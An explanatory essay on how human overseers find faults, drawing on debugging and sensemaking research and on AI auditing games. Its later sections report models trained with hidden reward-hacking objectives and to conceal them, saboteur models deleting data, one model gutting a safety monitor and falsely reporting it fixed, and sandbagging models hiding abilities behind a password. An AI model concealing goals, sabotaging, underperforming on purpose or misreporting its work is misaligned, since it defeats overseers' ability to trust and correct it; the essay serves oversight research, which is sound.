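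These effects may differ in size on larger tasks. A pointer to the right line saves little time in a 40-line program, where people can look at everything, but it could save hours in the text editor's 65,000 lines. The explanations also came close to giving away the answer, because Alaboudi and LaToza adapted the correct one from a published solution to the same problem.

They also watched videos of three developers debugging their own projects with full internet access, and all three got stuck without a correct hypothesis. One spent about 20 minutes trying online explanations for an error message. Two viewers then suggested that he had not connected his program properly to a library of ready-made code. He searched for three words on that subject and soon fixed the problem. His search improved because the viewers had given him an idea of what to search for.

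### Do experts search better or recognize more?

We can write the chance of finding a fault as

P(find) = P(reach) × P(recognize, once reached)

Suppose Ana reaches the faulty code 90% of the time and recognizes the fault in 40% of those cases, while Ben reaches it 60% of the time and recognizes the fault in 60% of those. Both find 36% of faults. A tool that always takes them to the faulty code would raise Ana to 40% and Ben to 60%. If training instead raised recognition to 80% for both, Ana would find 72% of faults and Ben 48%.

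The studies fit this picture fairly well. When the material is small, as in the web programs, almost everyone reaches the fault, and success depends on recognizing it. When it is large, some people never get to the right place, as happened to one of Robillard's developers. The developers in LaToza's study also worked in a large program, but the researchers gave them starting points, which probably made search less important.

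Knowledge and strategy also affect each other, because a person who knows more can ignore more while searching. The available studies therefore can't show how much of experts' advantage comes from strategy. None of them randomly assigned people to a strategy, so a methodical search may partly be a sign of knowledge. Teaching experiments could separate the two by giving people a strategy without the knowledge that usually comes with it.

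On balance, knowledge seems to explain more of the difference between programmers than the order in which they read code. Michaeli and Romeike (2019) cite a classification of the knowledge that debugging can require, which includes what the program does, what it is supposed to do, the programming language, typical bugs and debugging techniques. Someone could be strong in one and weak in another, so "expert" may be too coarse a label for choosing an overseer.

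Two habits seem useful even for people without special knowledge. One is searching for the answer to a specific question, and the other is asking what else should be true if a suspicion is right. In Vessey's study, programmers could have used the second habit to rule out the most popular wrong guess with only the printed report. The experiment with the coding agent is also consistent with both habits being useful, since people who did only generic checks rarely exposed a silent failure.

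### From code to AI models

The programmers in all these studies knew either that something was wrong or what they had to change. Most of them could also compare the program's behavior with a correct result or a list of requirements. An overseer may lack some or all of this information, depending on what they are examining.

| | Ordinary program | One run by an agent | A model as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
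| Does the same input give the same result? | Usually | Often not, because the agent may take a different route | Often not, because replies vary |
| Can a person trace how the result arose? | Yes, line by line | Partly, through the recorded steps | Not by reading it like a program |
| Is there a standard of correct behavior? | Often a specification or tests | The user's request, which may be incomplete | General rules at most, which can't cover every situation |

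The lessons from debugging apply most directly to code written by an agent, because a reviewer can rerun and trace it like any other code.

Backward search should also work on the transcript of an agent's run. An overseer can take a claim from the agent's final report and trace it back to the step that is supposed to support it. An overseer of the agent that built a website in the wrong folder could have asked how the agent knew which folder it was in. This would have led them to the command that failed without any output. They could have done this without knowing anything about websites, but they would have had to doubt a claim that looked routine.

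Testing a suspicion about a model takes more repetition than testing one about a program. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its replies to a certain question, and an auditor suspects that one phrase in the question is responsible. The auditor removes the phrase and gets five replies without flattery. If the phrase had no effect, this would still happen about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The auditor would need 14 such replies to bring that probability below 5%, or 59 if the behavior normally appeared in 5% of replies. A programmer used to changing one line and running the program once could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a model.

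An auditor also can't search a model the way the methodical developers searched the text editor. Their programming tool could list every place the program used a particular name, so they could be fairly sure they had seen the relevant code. There is no such list of situations in which a model might show loyalty to a particular country, so the auditor has to think of them one by one (questions about trade, history or a border dispute, for example) and can't tell from the model how many are missing.

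## How do people build an explanation from evidence, and why do they keep wrong ones?

An auditor who has questioned a model about trade, history and a border dispute still has to work out what the replies have in common. Researchers call this sensemaking. They have studied it mostly in intelligence analysts, office workers and people debugging spreadsheets, none of whom were overseeing AI, so their findings can only suggest how an overseer might come to believe a wrong explanation and keep it.

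### What it costs to change categories

*The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) describes how a team at Xerox designed a training course to teach technicians what 21 kinds of laser printer had in common. Each printer came with 10 to 20 documents, some of them 300 pages long, so the team needed a standard form for recording the important facts.

The first form had no place for a printer's components or the ways it could fail. The team made three major changes to it. Even with the third version, two people could reasonably describe the same printer differently, because the form didn't clearly distinguish subsystems from components.

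Russell and colleagues describe building an explanation from evidence as a loop. People choose a way to represent their information, start filling it in, notice what doesn't fit and change the representation. The researchers call the misfits "residue", which includes facts that have no place in the representation and categories that nobody uses.

The cost of making sense of something then has three parts:

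C_sensemaking = C_representation + C_encoding + C_data

It takes work to find a good representation, find the data to put in it, and fill it in. In the printer project, finding and recording the data took over 75% of the total time. A small group spent two months designing and trying out the forms, and then three larger efforts took another five months. If the team had discovered a missing category near the end, they would have had to go back through thousands of pages.

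An auditor can get into the same position. Suppose the auditor has sorted 300 transcripts by the user's profession, then wonders whether the user's opinions matter more. At two minutes per transcript, adding the new category takes 10 hours. After 20 transcripts, it would have taken 40 minutes. Even an open-minded auditor therefore has a reason to keep the old categories late in the job. Russell and colleagues did not measure whether people do this, but it follows from their account of the effort involved.

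People also sort evidence by categories they never write down. *Iceberg Sensemaking* (2024), which presents a model of data analysis, separates these tacit schemas from explicit ones and directs analysts to put the tacit ones into words. Auditors can change an explicit category, such as a spreadsheet column, more easily than an assumption they haven't noticed making.

### From a pile of material to a conclusion

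In 2005, Pirolli and Card, who also developed information foraging theory, published a more detailed model based on the work of intelligence analysts. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes the model's two loops. In the foraging loop, an analyst searches for information, filters it and extracts the useful parts. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst develops the explanation that best fits the evidence.

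For an auditor with 500 transcripts, the stages might look like this:

1. The auditor opens 60 transcripts that seem relevant. Pirolli and Card call this smaller collection the "shoebox".
2. The auditor copies a dozen suspicious replies into an evidence file.
3. The auditor groups the replies by subject, which gives a schema, or overview of how they fit together.
4. The auditor forms a hypothesis, such as "the model favors one country", and gathers arguments for it.
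5. The auditor writes the report.

The analyst can also work backward from a hypothesis to the raw material. This matters because anything the auditor leaves out of the shoebox can't affect the conclusion unless the auditor goes back for it.

### How a frame shapes the evidence

In their 2007 data/frame theory, Klein, Phillips and colleagues gave the explanation a larger role. A frame is the working explanation a person uses to interpret new evidence, and it can be a story, a map or a plan. In *Klein et al*, his notes on the theory, Matuschak lists eight purposes of sensemaking, including detecting a problem, explaining it and anticipating what might happen next.

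When new evidence arrives, a person may elaborate their frame, question it, compare it with another or replace it. Take the agent that built a website in the wrong folder after a command failed without any output. An overseer who believes the agent is in the right folder may elaborate that frame by adding the new files to it. If an expected file is missing, the overseer may question the frame, then compare it with the possibility that the agent is somewhere else. Once they replace the frame, the empty output at step 2, which hardly counted as evidence before, becomes the most important line in the transcript.

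People can also preserve a frame by explaining away awkward evidence. The overseer might assume that someone renamed the missing file, or that a command printed nothing because it succeeded. These assumptions are often reasonable, because both things do happen, and someone who abandoned their explanation at every oddity would never finish a review. But each assumption can be plausible by itself, so the overseer may accept five without asking how likely it is that all five are true.

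Klein and colleagues argue that experts reason much as novices do but have a richer set of frames. That fits the debugging studies, in which experts often recognized what a piece of code was for while novices were still working through it line by line.

### Where the models disagree

Pirolli and Card's model starts with a mass of material, which the analyst gradually turns into an explanation. Klein and colleagues doubt that anyone can collect evidence without some explanation, or frame, already in mind, because a transcript contains thousands of details and the frame determines which ones seem to matter. Better search tools should help if overseers mostly lack evidence, but if they mostly have the wrong frame, more evidence may only give them more to explain away.

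Alaboudi and LaToza's debugging experiment gives some support to the second view, because explaining a fault to developers helped them far more than showing them its location. But the programs were very short, and search could matter much more when there are 500 transcripts to look through.

The models also differ over why people change their minds. Russell and colleagues say people change a representation mainly to reduce the effort a task takes or improve the result, and residue shows them where it needs changing. Klein and colleagues say people change a frame because events violate the expectations it gave them. Someone whose explanation is tidy and easy to use but wrong has little reason to change it until something fails to fit.

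### Analysts who missed the key documents

In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) tested how professionals cope with too much material. They asked ten intelligence analysts, with 7 to 30 years of experience, to explain why the European rocket Ariane 501 had exploded in 1996 and what the immediate consequences were. None had followed the subject closely. The analysts could search about 2,000 documents by keyword, in sessions of three to four hours, and then gave a spoken briefing.

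The researchers had identified nine documents as especially informative. They left out two of the ten analysts, one who investigated a different satellite failure and one who refused to continue without a printer. Four of the other eight based their analysis at least partly on one of the nine documents.

| | Relied on at least one of the best documents | Relied on none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 4 | 4 |
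| Average experience | 10.5 years | 11 years |
| Time spent on the analysis | 68–96 minutes | 24–44 minutes |
| Documents read | 14–29 | 4–12 |
| Inaccurate statements in the briefings | 0 | 6 |

The four analysts who relied on none of the nine best documents missed them in different ways. One analyst's final search returned none of the nine, so reading more of the results would not have helped. Another's returned only one, which the analyst didn't open. A third had eight of the nine in a list of 194 results, but opened 12 documents and missed all eight. The fourth opened two of the nine but relied on other documents.

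The titles were poor guides to which documents were useful. "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board findings" and "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software" both had strong scent, foraging theory's term for cues that a source is worth opening. But the first was a short abstract with little information, while the second was one of the best documents.

Patterson and colleagues concluded that the successful analysts were more persistent. They considered nine other explanations, including better search strategies and knowledge of the subject, and found little evidence for them. With four people in each group, a trait unrelated to success would separate the groups perfectly about 3% of the time, so the difference in time spent is unlikely to be pure chance. But finding a good document may have caused some of the extra time, since a detailed account gives an analyst more to follow up.

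Persistence wasn't necessary for accuracy, either. One analyst worked for only 27 minutes, relied on none of the best documents, and said nothing inaccurate. Even the persistent analysts missed some of the nine documents without knowing it, and every analyst's briefing left out at least five of the 20 topics the researchers looked for.

### How wrong statements survived

Some of the errors came from assumptions the analysts had not checked. One analyst said that insurance would cover the loss of the rocket's satellites. Satellites are often insured, but these were unique scientific instruments on the first flight of a new rocket, and nobody had insured them. The claim was not in any document the analyst opened. In data/frame theory, the analyst supplied the missing information from their frame for a rocket launch.

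Other errors came from inaccurate documents. Two analysts read the same confidently written but wrong account of why the rocket had swiveled before exploding, and both also read a document that contradicted it. One noticed the conflict and chose the later, more authoritative account. The other read the contradicting document to find out why testing had not caught the software fault, and showed no sign of noticing the conflict. This analyst then stopped searching, explaining, "It doesn't look like anybody will have any different opinions."

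That analyst may have failed to notice the contradiction, rather than been defending a favorite theory. To notice a contradiction, a person has to remember the earlier account and be thinking about the same question when the new one appears. The software made this harder by showing only one document at a time. An overseer who reads step 80 of a transcript to check an agent's arithmetic could likewise miss that it contradicts something the agent reported at step 12.

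The hardest errors to catch came from statements that had been correct when written. Just after the explosion, a scientist said the satellite program would end. A month later there was talk of rebuilding one satellite, and within seven months the plan was to rebuild all four. The analyst who had read the early report told the researchers the program was over. Checking that report against a second source from the same week would only have made the analyst more certain. An agent's transcript can mislead a reader in the same way if, for example, the agent reports that all tests pass and then changes the code.

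Patterson and colleagues found that the analysts mostly compared other people's explanations and judged which writer to trust, because the documents already contained those explanations. The researchers had expected them to collect observations, list the possible causes and choose the one that explained the most, but saw little of this. An overseer who reads an agent's summary is in a similar position, except that all the accounts may come from the agent. If they do, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent writers.

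### Spreadsheet users who lost their way

*End-User Debugging Strategies* (Grigoreanu, Burnett and colleagues, 2012) used Pirolli and Card's model to trace how people debugged a spreadsheet that calculated students' grades. The spreadsheet had 1,718 cells and ten planted errors, all taken from mistakes earlier users had made in it. Eight students, none of them trained programmers, had 45 minutes to find and fix the errors.

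They were much better at seeing that a formula was wrong than at working out what was wrong with it. They were right 41 of the 44 times they called a formula faulty, but only 26 of their 51 attempts to fix one succeeded.

The researchers then studied four people closely: the most and least successful woman and the most and least successful man. All four spent at least half of their time gathering information. The two successful participants fixed six errors each. The woman surveyed most of the spreadsheet before making her corrections in a batch, and all of them were right. The man pursued each error as soon as he found it and made eight failed attempts.

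Both approaches had drawbacks. The woman noticed a suspicious formula after 12 minutes, decided to continue her survey and never returned to it. She later spent more than ten minutes going through Excel's automatic warnings, which led her to only one more error. The man worked on the hardest error from minute 8 to minute 32 and meanwhile missed easier ones. Grigoreanu and colleagues connect the two approaches with a theory about how men and women process information, but the theory can't be tested with only one successful man and one successful woman.

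The two unsuccessful participants got stuck trying to work out how their evidence fit together. During the first half of the session, they spent minutes at a time on this without finding an error, then usually went back to gathering material. One said she would focus on the letter grades and ignore the total points, then spent the next six minutes on the total points. The two successful participants moved quickly from evidence to a pattern to an idea for a fix.

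Wrong pictures may last partly because people rarely reconsider them when a proposed fix fails. The four participants almost never went directly from a hypothesis back to how they thought the spreadsheet worked. Two did so once each, and the other two never did. More often, they tried another fix or started again with new information. The researchers inferred these steps from what people said and clicked, so some participants may have revised their picture silently. Comparing only the best and worst performers also leaves the same doubt about cause and effect as in the studies of programmers.

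Later work casts doubt on the idea that developers move step by step from evidence to hypothesis. *Recording and Interpreting Developer Behaviour in Programming Tasks* (Schröer and Koschke, 2024) reports that Piorkowski and colleagues looked for the sequences Grigoreanu's group had described and did not find them. Developers went back and forth between neighboring stages, or reached the last stage and started over.

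Schröer and Koschke saw similar behavior in 51 recordings of people changing or repairing a program, 32 of whom succeeded. They had to infer what people understood from actions such as scrolling, which is a rough guide. They also note that someone can repeat all the apparently useful actions and still not recognize the right change. An employer therefore shouldn't judge overseers by whether they follow the stages in order.

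### Tests that can only agree

In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. Many people guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24. Every set fitted, so they became confident. But the rule was "numbers in increasing order", and they could have found their mistake by trying 1, 2, 7.

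People tend to test a hypothesis on cases that should have the property in question if the hypothesis is right. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this a positive test strategy. Someone using it may be willing to give up a wrong rule but keep it because they never run a test that would expose it.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model flatters users who state a profession. A nurse says that a weak business plan is brilliant, and the model agrees. The auditor tries the same opinion from a lawyer, a teacher and an engineer, and the model flatters them all. The model actually flatters anyone who states an opinion. The auditor includes an opinion in every prompt to see how the model responds to it, but also includes a profession each time, so the tests can't show which one causes the flattery.

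| Prompt | Auditor's rule predicts | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse praises a weak plan | Flattery | Flattery |
| A lawyer praises a weak plan | Flattery | Flattery |
| Someone with no stated profession praises a weak plan | No flattery | Flattery |

Testing fifty more professions would only confirm the auditor's explanation fifty more times. If the prompt contains an opinion, it can expose the mistake only if it leaves out the profession. Without that test, the auditor's report would describe a real failure but make it look much narrower than it is, and the developer might fix it only for users who mention their jobs.

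### When positive testing is sensible

Klayman and Ha argue that many findings researchers had labeled "confirmation bias" are better understood as positive testing, an often good strategy of checking cases that the hypothesis predicts will have a property. It can prove the hypothesis wrong, because those cases may turn out not to have the property. It works particularly well when the property is rare and the hypothesis predicts it in about as many cases as actually have it.

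In a hypothetical example, an auditor has 1,000 conversations with a model and can test any that the rule covers or any that it doesn't. The table compares a rule that is partly right with one that is too narrow.

| | Partly right rule | Rule that is too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the rule covers | 50 | 50 |
| Conversations with flattery | 50 | 200 |
| Conversations in both groups | 30 | 50 |
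| Chance that testing a covered conversation exposes the mistake | 40% | 0% |
| Chance that testing any other conversation exposes it | 2% | 16% |

With the partly right rule, 20 of the 50 covered conversations contain no flattery, so a positive test has a 40% chance of exposing the mistake. Only 20 of the 950 conversations outside the rule contain flattery, so a random test there has about a 2% chance. An auditor told always to look for exceptions outside the rule would waste most of their time.

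Positive testing fails when the rule is too narrow, meaning that every case it covers shows flattery but other cases do too. Every positive test then fits the rule, no matter how many the auditor runs. Positive tests would expose a rule that was too broad, because some of the cases it covered would not show flattery.

The auditor doesn't know in advance which mistake they have made, so it makes sense to use both kinds of test. For tests outside the rule, removing the profession from a prompt and leaving the rest unchanged is much more informative than picking a random conversation that doesn't mention a profession, because most of those contain nothing to flatter.

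A model's replies vary, so the auditor should repeat each test and compare how often flattery occurs with and without a profession. A profession might make flattery more common without being necessary for it.

Positive testing explains only some of the wrong beliefs people keep. The analyst who overlooked a contradiction about the rocket, for example, had already read the evidence against the inaccurate account. Pirolli also mentions a 2004 study by Cheikes and colleagues in which all participants showed signs of confirmation bias, but those who used a structured method of comparing hypotheses distorted the evidence less.

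### Making sense of a model's behavior

Cabrera and colleagues (2022) applied sensemaking directly to AI in *What Did My AI Learn?*, a paper about how data scientists come to understand a model. They divide the process into four stages, which the flattery example can illustrate:

- **Surprise:** The auditor notices behavior they did not expect, such as a model praising a nurse's weak plan.
- **Schemas:** The auditor collects similar cases and sorts them into groups, perhaps by profession.
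- **Hypotheses:** The auditor proposes a general rule about when the model flatters people.
- **Assessment:** The auditor gathers more cases to see whether the rule holds.

The first stage depends on what the auditor already expects. Someone who thinks chat assistants are always polite may read the praise without recognizing it as a failure, because it fits their frame, and never start investigating.

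Cabrera and colleagues used the stages to design a tool for analyzing image-and-text models, then watched ten data scientists use it to choose an image-captioning model. The data scientists found and checked a variety of behaviors, and the stages matched how they thought about the task. Their study is closer to auditing than the rocket and spreadsheet studies, but it didn't test whether people who follow the stages miss fewer failures. Researchers later used the same stages in AdaTest++, a tool for auditing language models.

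An auditor could complete all four stages and still believe the wrong rule about flattery. If the first surprising case involves a nurse, the auditor may naturally sort the next cases by profession, then assess the rule by testing more professions. To find the mistake, the auditor would have to re-sort the same cases by something else, which the spreadsheet users rarely did once they had a hypothesis.

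## What did successful auditors of language models do differently?

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an auditing game in which four teams investigated the same language model. The model added chocolate to recipes that didn't need it, gave the populations of countries it mentioned, and ended poems with a verse about the poem. Three teams took between 1.5 and 31 hours to find out what these strange habits had in common. The fourth spent more than 70 hours and never found out.

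This game and the other studies in this section are direct evidence about people testing AI systems, but most involve only a handful of people. The teams in this game also differed in both what they could look at and what they did.

### The model's hidden objective

AI developers often train a chat model using a reward model, which scores the chat model's replies by imitating human judgments. Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They had an AI write documents presenting these errors as the findings of a fictional Oxford study, and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on them.

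They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide why it did so. The model also began to exploit the other five more often without being trained to. This suggested that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, not only a list of habits.

The teams knew none of this. They had about a day to look for anything worrying before the organizers asked them to explain the verses at the end of the poems. To succeed, a team had to trace the verses to the reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors. The list was easy to complete once a team knew what to look for, so the organizers measured how long each team took to discover that the model contained information about the errors.

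| Team | What it could use | Total hours of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's internal workings and its training data | 1.5 | Found the objective |
| 2 | The same as team 1 | 31 | Found the objective |
| 3 | The same, but without one tool for examining the internal workings | 10 | Found the objective |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 70 | Identified under 15% of the related behaviors and not their cause |

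### How the three successful teams found it

Team 3 had to work without a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate "features". Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the passages of training data on which it is most active. An auditor can therefore use a feature to get from something the model does to a document it learned from.

One researcher made Team 1's discovery, starting from the game's instructions, which asked about worrying behavior, rather than from anything the model had done. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with such behavior and went through almost 200 of the features most active at the end of it. One of them led to the documents about reward models. The researcher would have found that feature much sooner by looking at a different word in the sentence.

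Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its strange habits. The team found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a movie, and then examined similar features. One led to training conversations that still contained traces of the model's private planning that the organizers had meant to remove. The team used these to draw out more habits. They then gave the model a list of the habits they had found, and the eighth most active feature pointed to the documents.

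Team 3 relied on prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The team collected hundreds of continuations and noticed that some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. It first searched the training data for two people's names from a training conversation. The search for one name found a document about the errors, because the AI that wrote the fictional documents kept reusing the same few names. This was lucky, but the team was about to search for reward models and the Oxford study, which would also have worked.

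These accounts leave out most of the dead ends. Two teams spent time on the model's belief that the year was 2025. Some looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model kept inserting. Both clues came from the fictional documents, many of which were set in 2025 and some of which said that reward models prefer such figures. The auditors had noticed something real but misinterpreted it. Marks and colleagues don't say which teams followed which false leads, so we can't tell whether the faster teams were better at avoiding them.

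Team 3 also missed a shortcut. When it had the model write text without a prompt, a few of the long passages briefly mentioned the errors. Nobody noticed, much as radiologists can look at a nodule without recognizing it.

### Turning an odd behavior into a search

Only one in 10,000 documents in the training data was about the errors, so an auditor picking documents at random would have to read about 10,000 to find one. After the game, Marks and colleagues tested how much different searches would have helped.

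| Search of the training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Contains "AI model" | 1 in 2 results was about the errors |
| Contains "Python" and "CamelCase" | 1 in 4 |
| Contains "reward hack" | 1 in 7 |
| Contains "movie" and "recommend" | Fewer than 1 in 400 |
| Similar in meaning to "Recommending popular movies" | The 32nd result was about the errors |
| Similar in meaning to "Always writing numbers with decimal places" | The first result was about the errors |

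A search for exact words works if few other documents use them, so it suits a Python naming style better than movie recommendations, which are common on ordinary web pages. Searching by meaning was more reliable, but it failed for the verses at the end of the poems, the habit the organizers would have asked about.

Queries that described a habit often worked, while queries that pasted in an example of it usually didn't. This is probably because a recipe with chocolate mostly resembles other recipes, while a sentence about an AI adding chocolate to recipes resembles a document that discusses the problem. An auditor therefore has to describe the behavior in the words that someone writing about it would use.

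Team 1 got the fastest result using a sparse autoencoder, but a much simpler tool could have done the same job. If the team's researcher had used the same sentence in an ordinary search by meaning, the 20th result would have been one of the documents.

Marks and colleagues already knew the answer when they chose these searches, and an auditor who didn't know it might never think of them. Real training data is also unlikely to contain documents that explain a model's flaw. Searching may therefore have helped more in the game than it would in most audits.

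### Why the fourth team got stuck

Team 4, five researchers from outside Anthropic, came close at times. For example, they asked the model to rate its tendency to please people from 1 to 10, and its answers averaged 8.5. But they couldn't rule out that someone had simply trained the model to have each of its habits.

The model would add verses to poems under either explanation, so collecting more poems can't help an auditor choose between them. An auditor can choose by checking the training conversations, which should contain examples of the habit if the developer taught it directly. They contained none, and every team except team 4 was able to check this.

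Through conversation alone, team 4 could have run a test that Marks and colleagues used to check that the model had learned a general aim. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as a preference for blocks of computer code, and then asked about a different article. The model adopted the preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians. A model with only a fixed set of habits would not be expected to show this difference.

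However, nobody would design that test without already suspecting reward models. Team 4 could have got the idea from the model, since Team 3 learned about the Oxford study just by talking to it. The model would also describe the study in detail when asked about it by name. Team 4 lacked the evidence to rule out wrong explanations, but it also never thought of the right question.

### Access or skill?

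The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and team 4, which had no access, failed. This pattern alone is weak evidence that access decided the outcome. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there would be a one-in-four chance of it being team 4.

The stronger evidence is that each of the three successful teams made its discovery by finding the documents, which team 4 couldn't search. Team 4 put in more than twice as many hours as any other team, so lack of effort doesn't explain its failure.

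Access alone wasn't enough, however. Before the game, a researcher with the same access as teams 1 and 2 spent nine hours testing an early version of the model, which may have been harder to audit, and failed to find the objective.

The game is much weaker evidence about whose strategy was best, because the teams also differed in size, tools and background. The researcher who succeeded in 90 minutes had trained the interpretability models that team 1 used, so familiarity with the tool may explain that result as much as a good plan does.

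The organizers had planned a single team with access to sparse autoencoders, but a member in New York found the documents before most of the team had woken up in California. The organizers then put this person, and anyone who had seen the solution, in a separate team, which became Team 1. The 90 minutes is therefore the time of the fastest person in a larger group. Without the split, two of three teams would have succeeded.

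Each team also played only once, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the leads people pursued depended a lot on chance. In another game, team 3 might not come across a useful name, and team 2 might start with a better feature.

To separate the effects of access from those of strategy, researchers would need to randomly assign people to several teams at each level of access and have each team audit several models.

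Testing auditors on several models would be important because a technique can work on one and fail on another. Marks and colleagues found that their model sometimes revealed its hidden objective when it wrote as someone other than the assistant. It did so in 1.2% of samples with one version of the technique and 11.4% with another. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave a different model the same objective and trained it to resist questioning, and both rates were nearly zero. They didn't run a game with human auditors, but an auditor who relied on this technique could look very skilled with the first model and learn nothing from the second.

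### Reading the worst transcripts

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later game at Anthropic that tested one human auditor on five models. The researchers trained three of the models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They didn't train these models to hide the sabotage. The other two models were not saboteurs. An automated auditor put the models through about 700 kinds of situation and produced roughly 2,100 transcripts, each scored for how worrying it was. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

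He judged all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. Someone guessing at random would get all five right once in 32 tries, or once in ten if they knew that exactly three were saboteurs.

The automated auditor's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The auditor almost always identified sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this information when it summarized thousands of them. Even the two ordinary models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, so a few cases of sabotage barely changed the averages.

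Suppose 2,000 transcripts would normally average 3 out of 10, but ten of them contain blatant sabotage and score 10. The average rises only to about 3.04. An auditor who sorts the transcripts by score, however, will see those ten first. Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by reading high-scoring transcripts, including ones that scored high for "bizarre" behavior.

Successful auditors found failures because they read the transcripts, some of which showed behavior that was hard to excuse. In one transcript, someone asked a model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model deleted the patterns the monitor was supposed to look for, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

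Bowman also had to avoid accusing the ordinary models. One of them had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. He looked for more examples of clear sabotage by that model, found none, and kept his estimate of the probability that it was a saboteur below 50%. An auditor who judged the model only by its worst transcript would probably have accused it wrongly.

We can't tell how much the result depended on Bowman's skill, since nobody else audited the same models. The saboteurs were also unusually easy to catch because they didn't try to hide. If a model did only slightly worse work than it could, each mistake might look accidental, and there might be no incriminating transcript. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that auditors might then have to compare average performance, the kind of figure that was so misleading here.

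### A team that flagged the wrong models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a game with a harder kind of flaw, sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by doing worse on a test than it could. Testers might then think a dangerous model is harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models and another team, of three or four people, tried to identify which were sandbagging.

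Two of the models were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on a wide range of tests unless its input included a password. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles. The other three were not sandbagging, but the first team had given two of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different instructions and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. This table gives their estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

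| Model | Truth | Estimate after 160 hours | Estimate after 240 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

To get a model right, the auditors had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for a sound model. By that standard, they were right about one model in the first phase and two by the end. The rules probably encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence, but their conclusions were also wrong. After the first phase, they said Cedar was the only model fit for release.

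The auditors' one success in that phase was partly luck. They correctly suspected that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking puzzles, but they were most confident about a set of reasoning tests, where it wasn't sandbagging.

The auditors had already flagged four of the five models, including every sound one, so more suspicion would only have led them to flag all five.

The auditors' expectations misled them about Yew, a copy of their weak trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look larger. They expected Yew to be more capable than the reference and became suspicious when it wasn't. For example, they noticed that it repeated commands that had already failed. This was ordinary behavior for a weak model, but it looked like pretense to them because they thought Yew was a strong one.

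The auditors also tried many instructions to see whether any produced a surprising jump in a model's scores. They included some that shouldn't help an honest model, such as Bible verses. But honest models also improved, and not always with the same instructions, so a jump was weak evidence of dishonesty. Trying many instructions also makes a jump by luck more likely. If each of 16 instructions has a 5% chance of producing an impressive jump by luck, there is a 56% chance that at least one will.

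One method did point to Cedar in the first phase. The auditors used probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and Cedar scored high on many tests. The auditors gave these scores little weight because double negatives also set the probes off and they couldn't be sure what the probes were detecting. They had also disregarded the probes on Oak after those failed a check, and later analysis showed that they were right to do so, which makes their caution about Cedar easier to defend in hindsight.

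In the second phase, the auditors trained a model on one correct answer to a test and measured how much its score on the whole test improved. Cedar improved hugely, which persuaded them that it had been hiding its ability. They ran out of time before trying this with Yew or with Oak on the hacking puzzles. Taylor and colleagues later tried it on the puzzles, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they think would have convinced the auditors. But the method also raised one score by 10 points for Baobab, a sound model, so it would not have prevented every false alarm.

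The same team had done much better in a trial game with simpler models, where it caught one of the two sandbaggers in 40 hours and raised no false alarms. An employer who saw only one of the two games would probably have judged these auditors either good or very poor, depending on which game it was.

The auditing game run by Marks and colleagues used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it couldn't test whether the three successful teams would wrongly report a hidden objective in a model without one.

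The games' results do agree on the value of access. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of its game, notes that the more promising methods need deeper access to a model than outside evaluators often get.

### How experts chose what to test

A few older studies looked at people doing smaller tasks. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues watched six researchers test a program that labels sentences as positive or negative. All six had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. They used AdaTest++, a tool in which a language model suggests sentences to try.

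The experts used two main strategies. One was to come up with categories of tests from what they already knew. They tried stereotypes, sarcasm and controversial topics, and one remembered research showing that language models have trouble with negation. When clearly positive and negative sentences produced no failures, another expert tried slightly positive ones.

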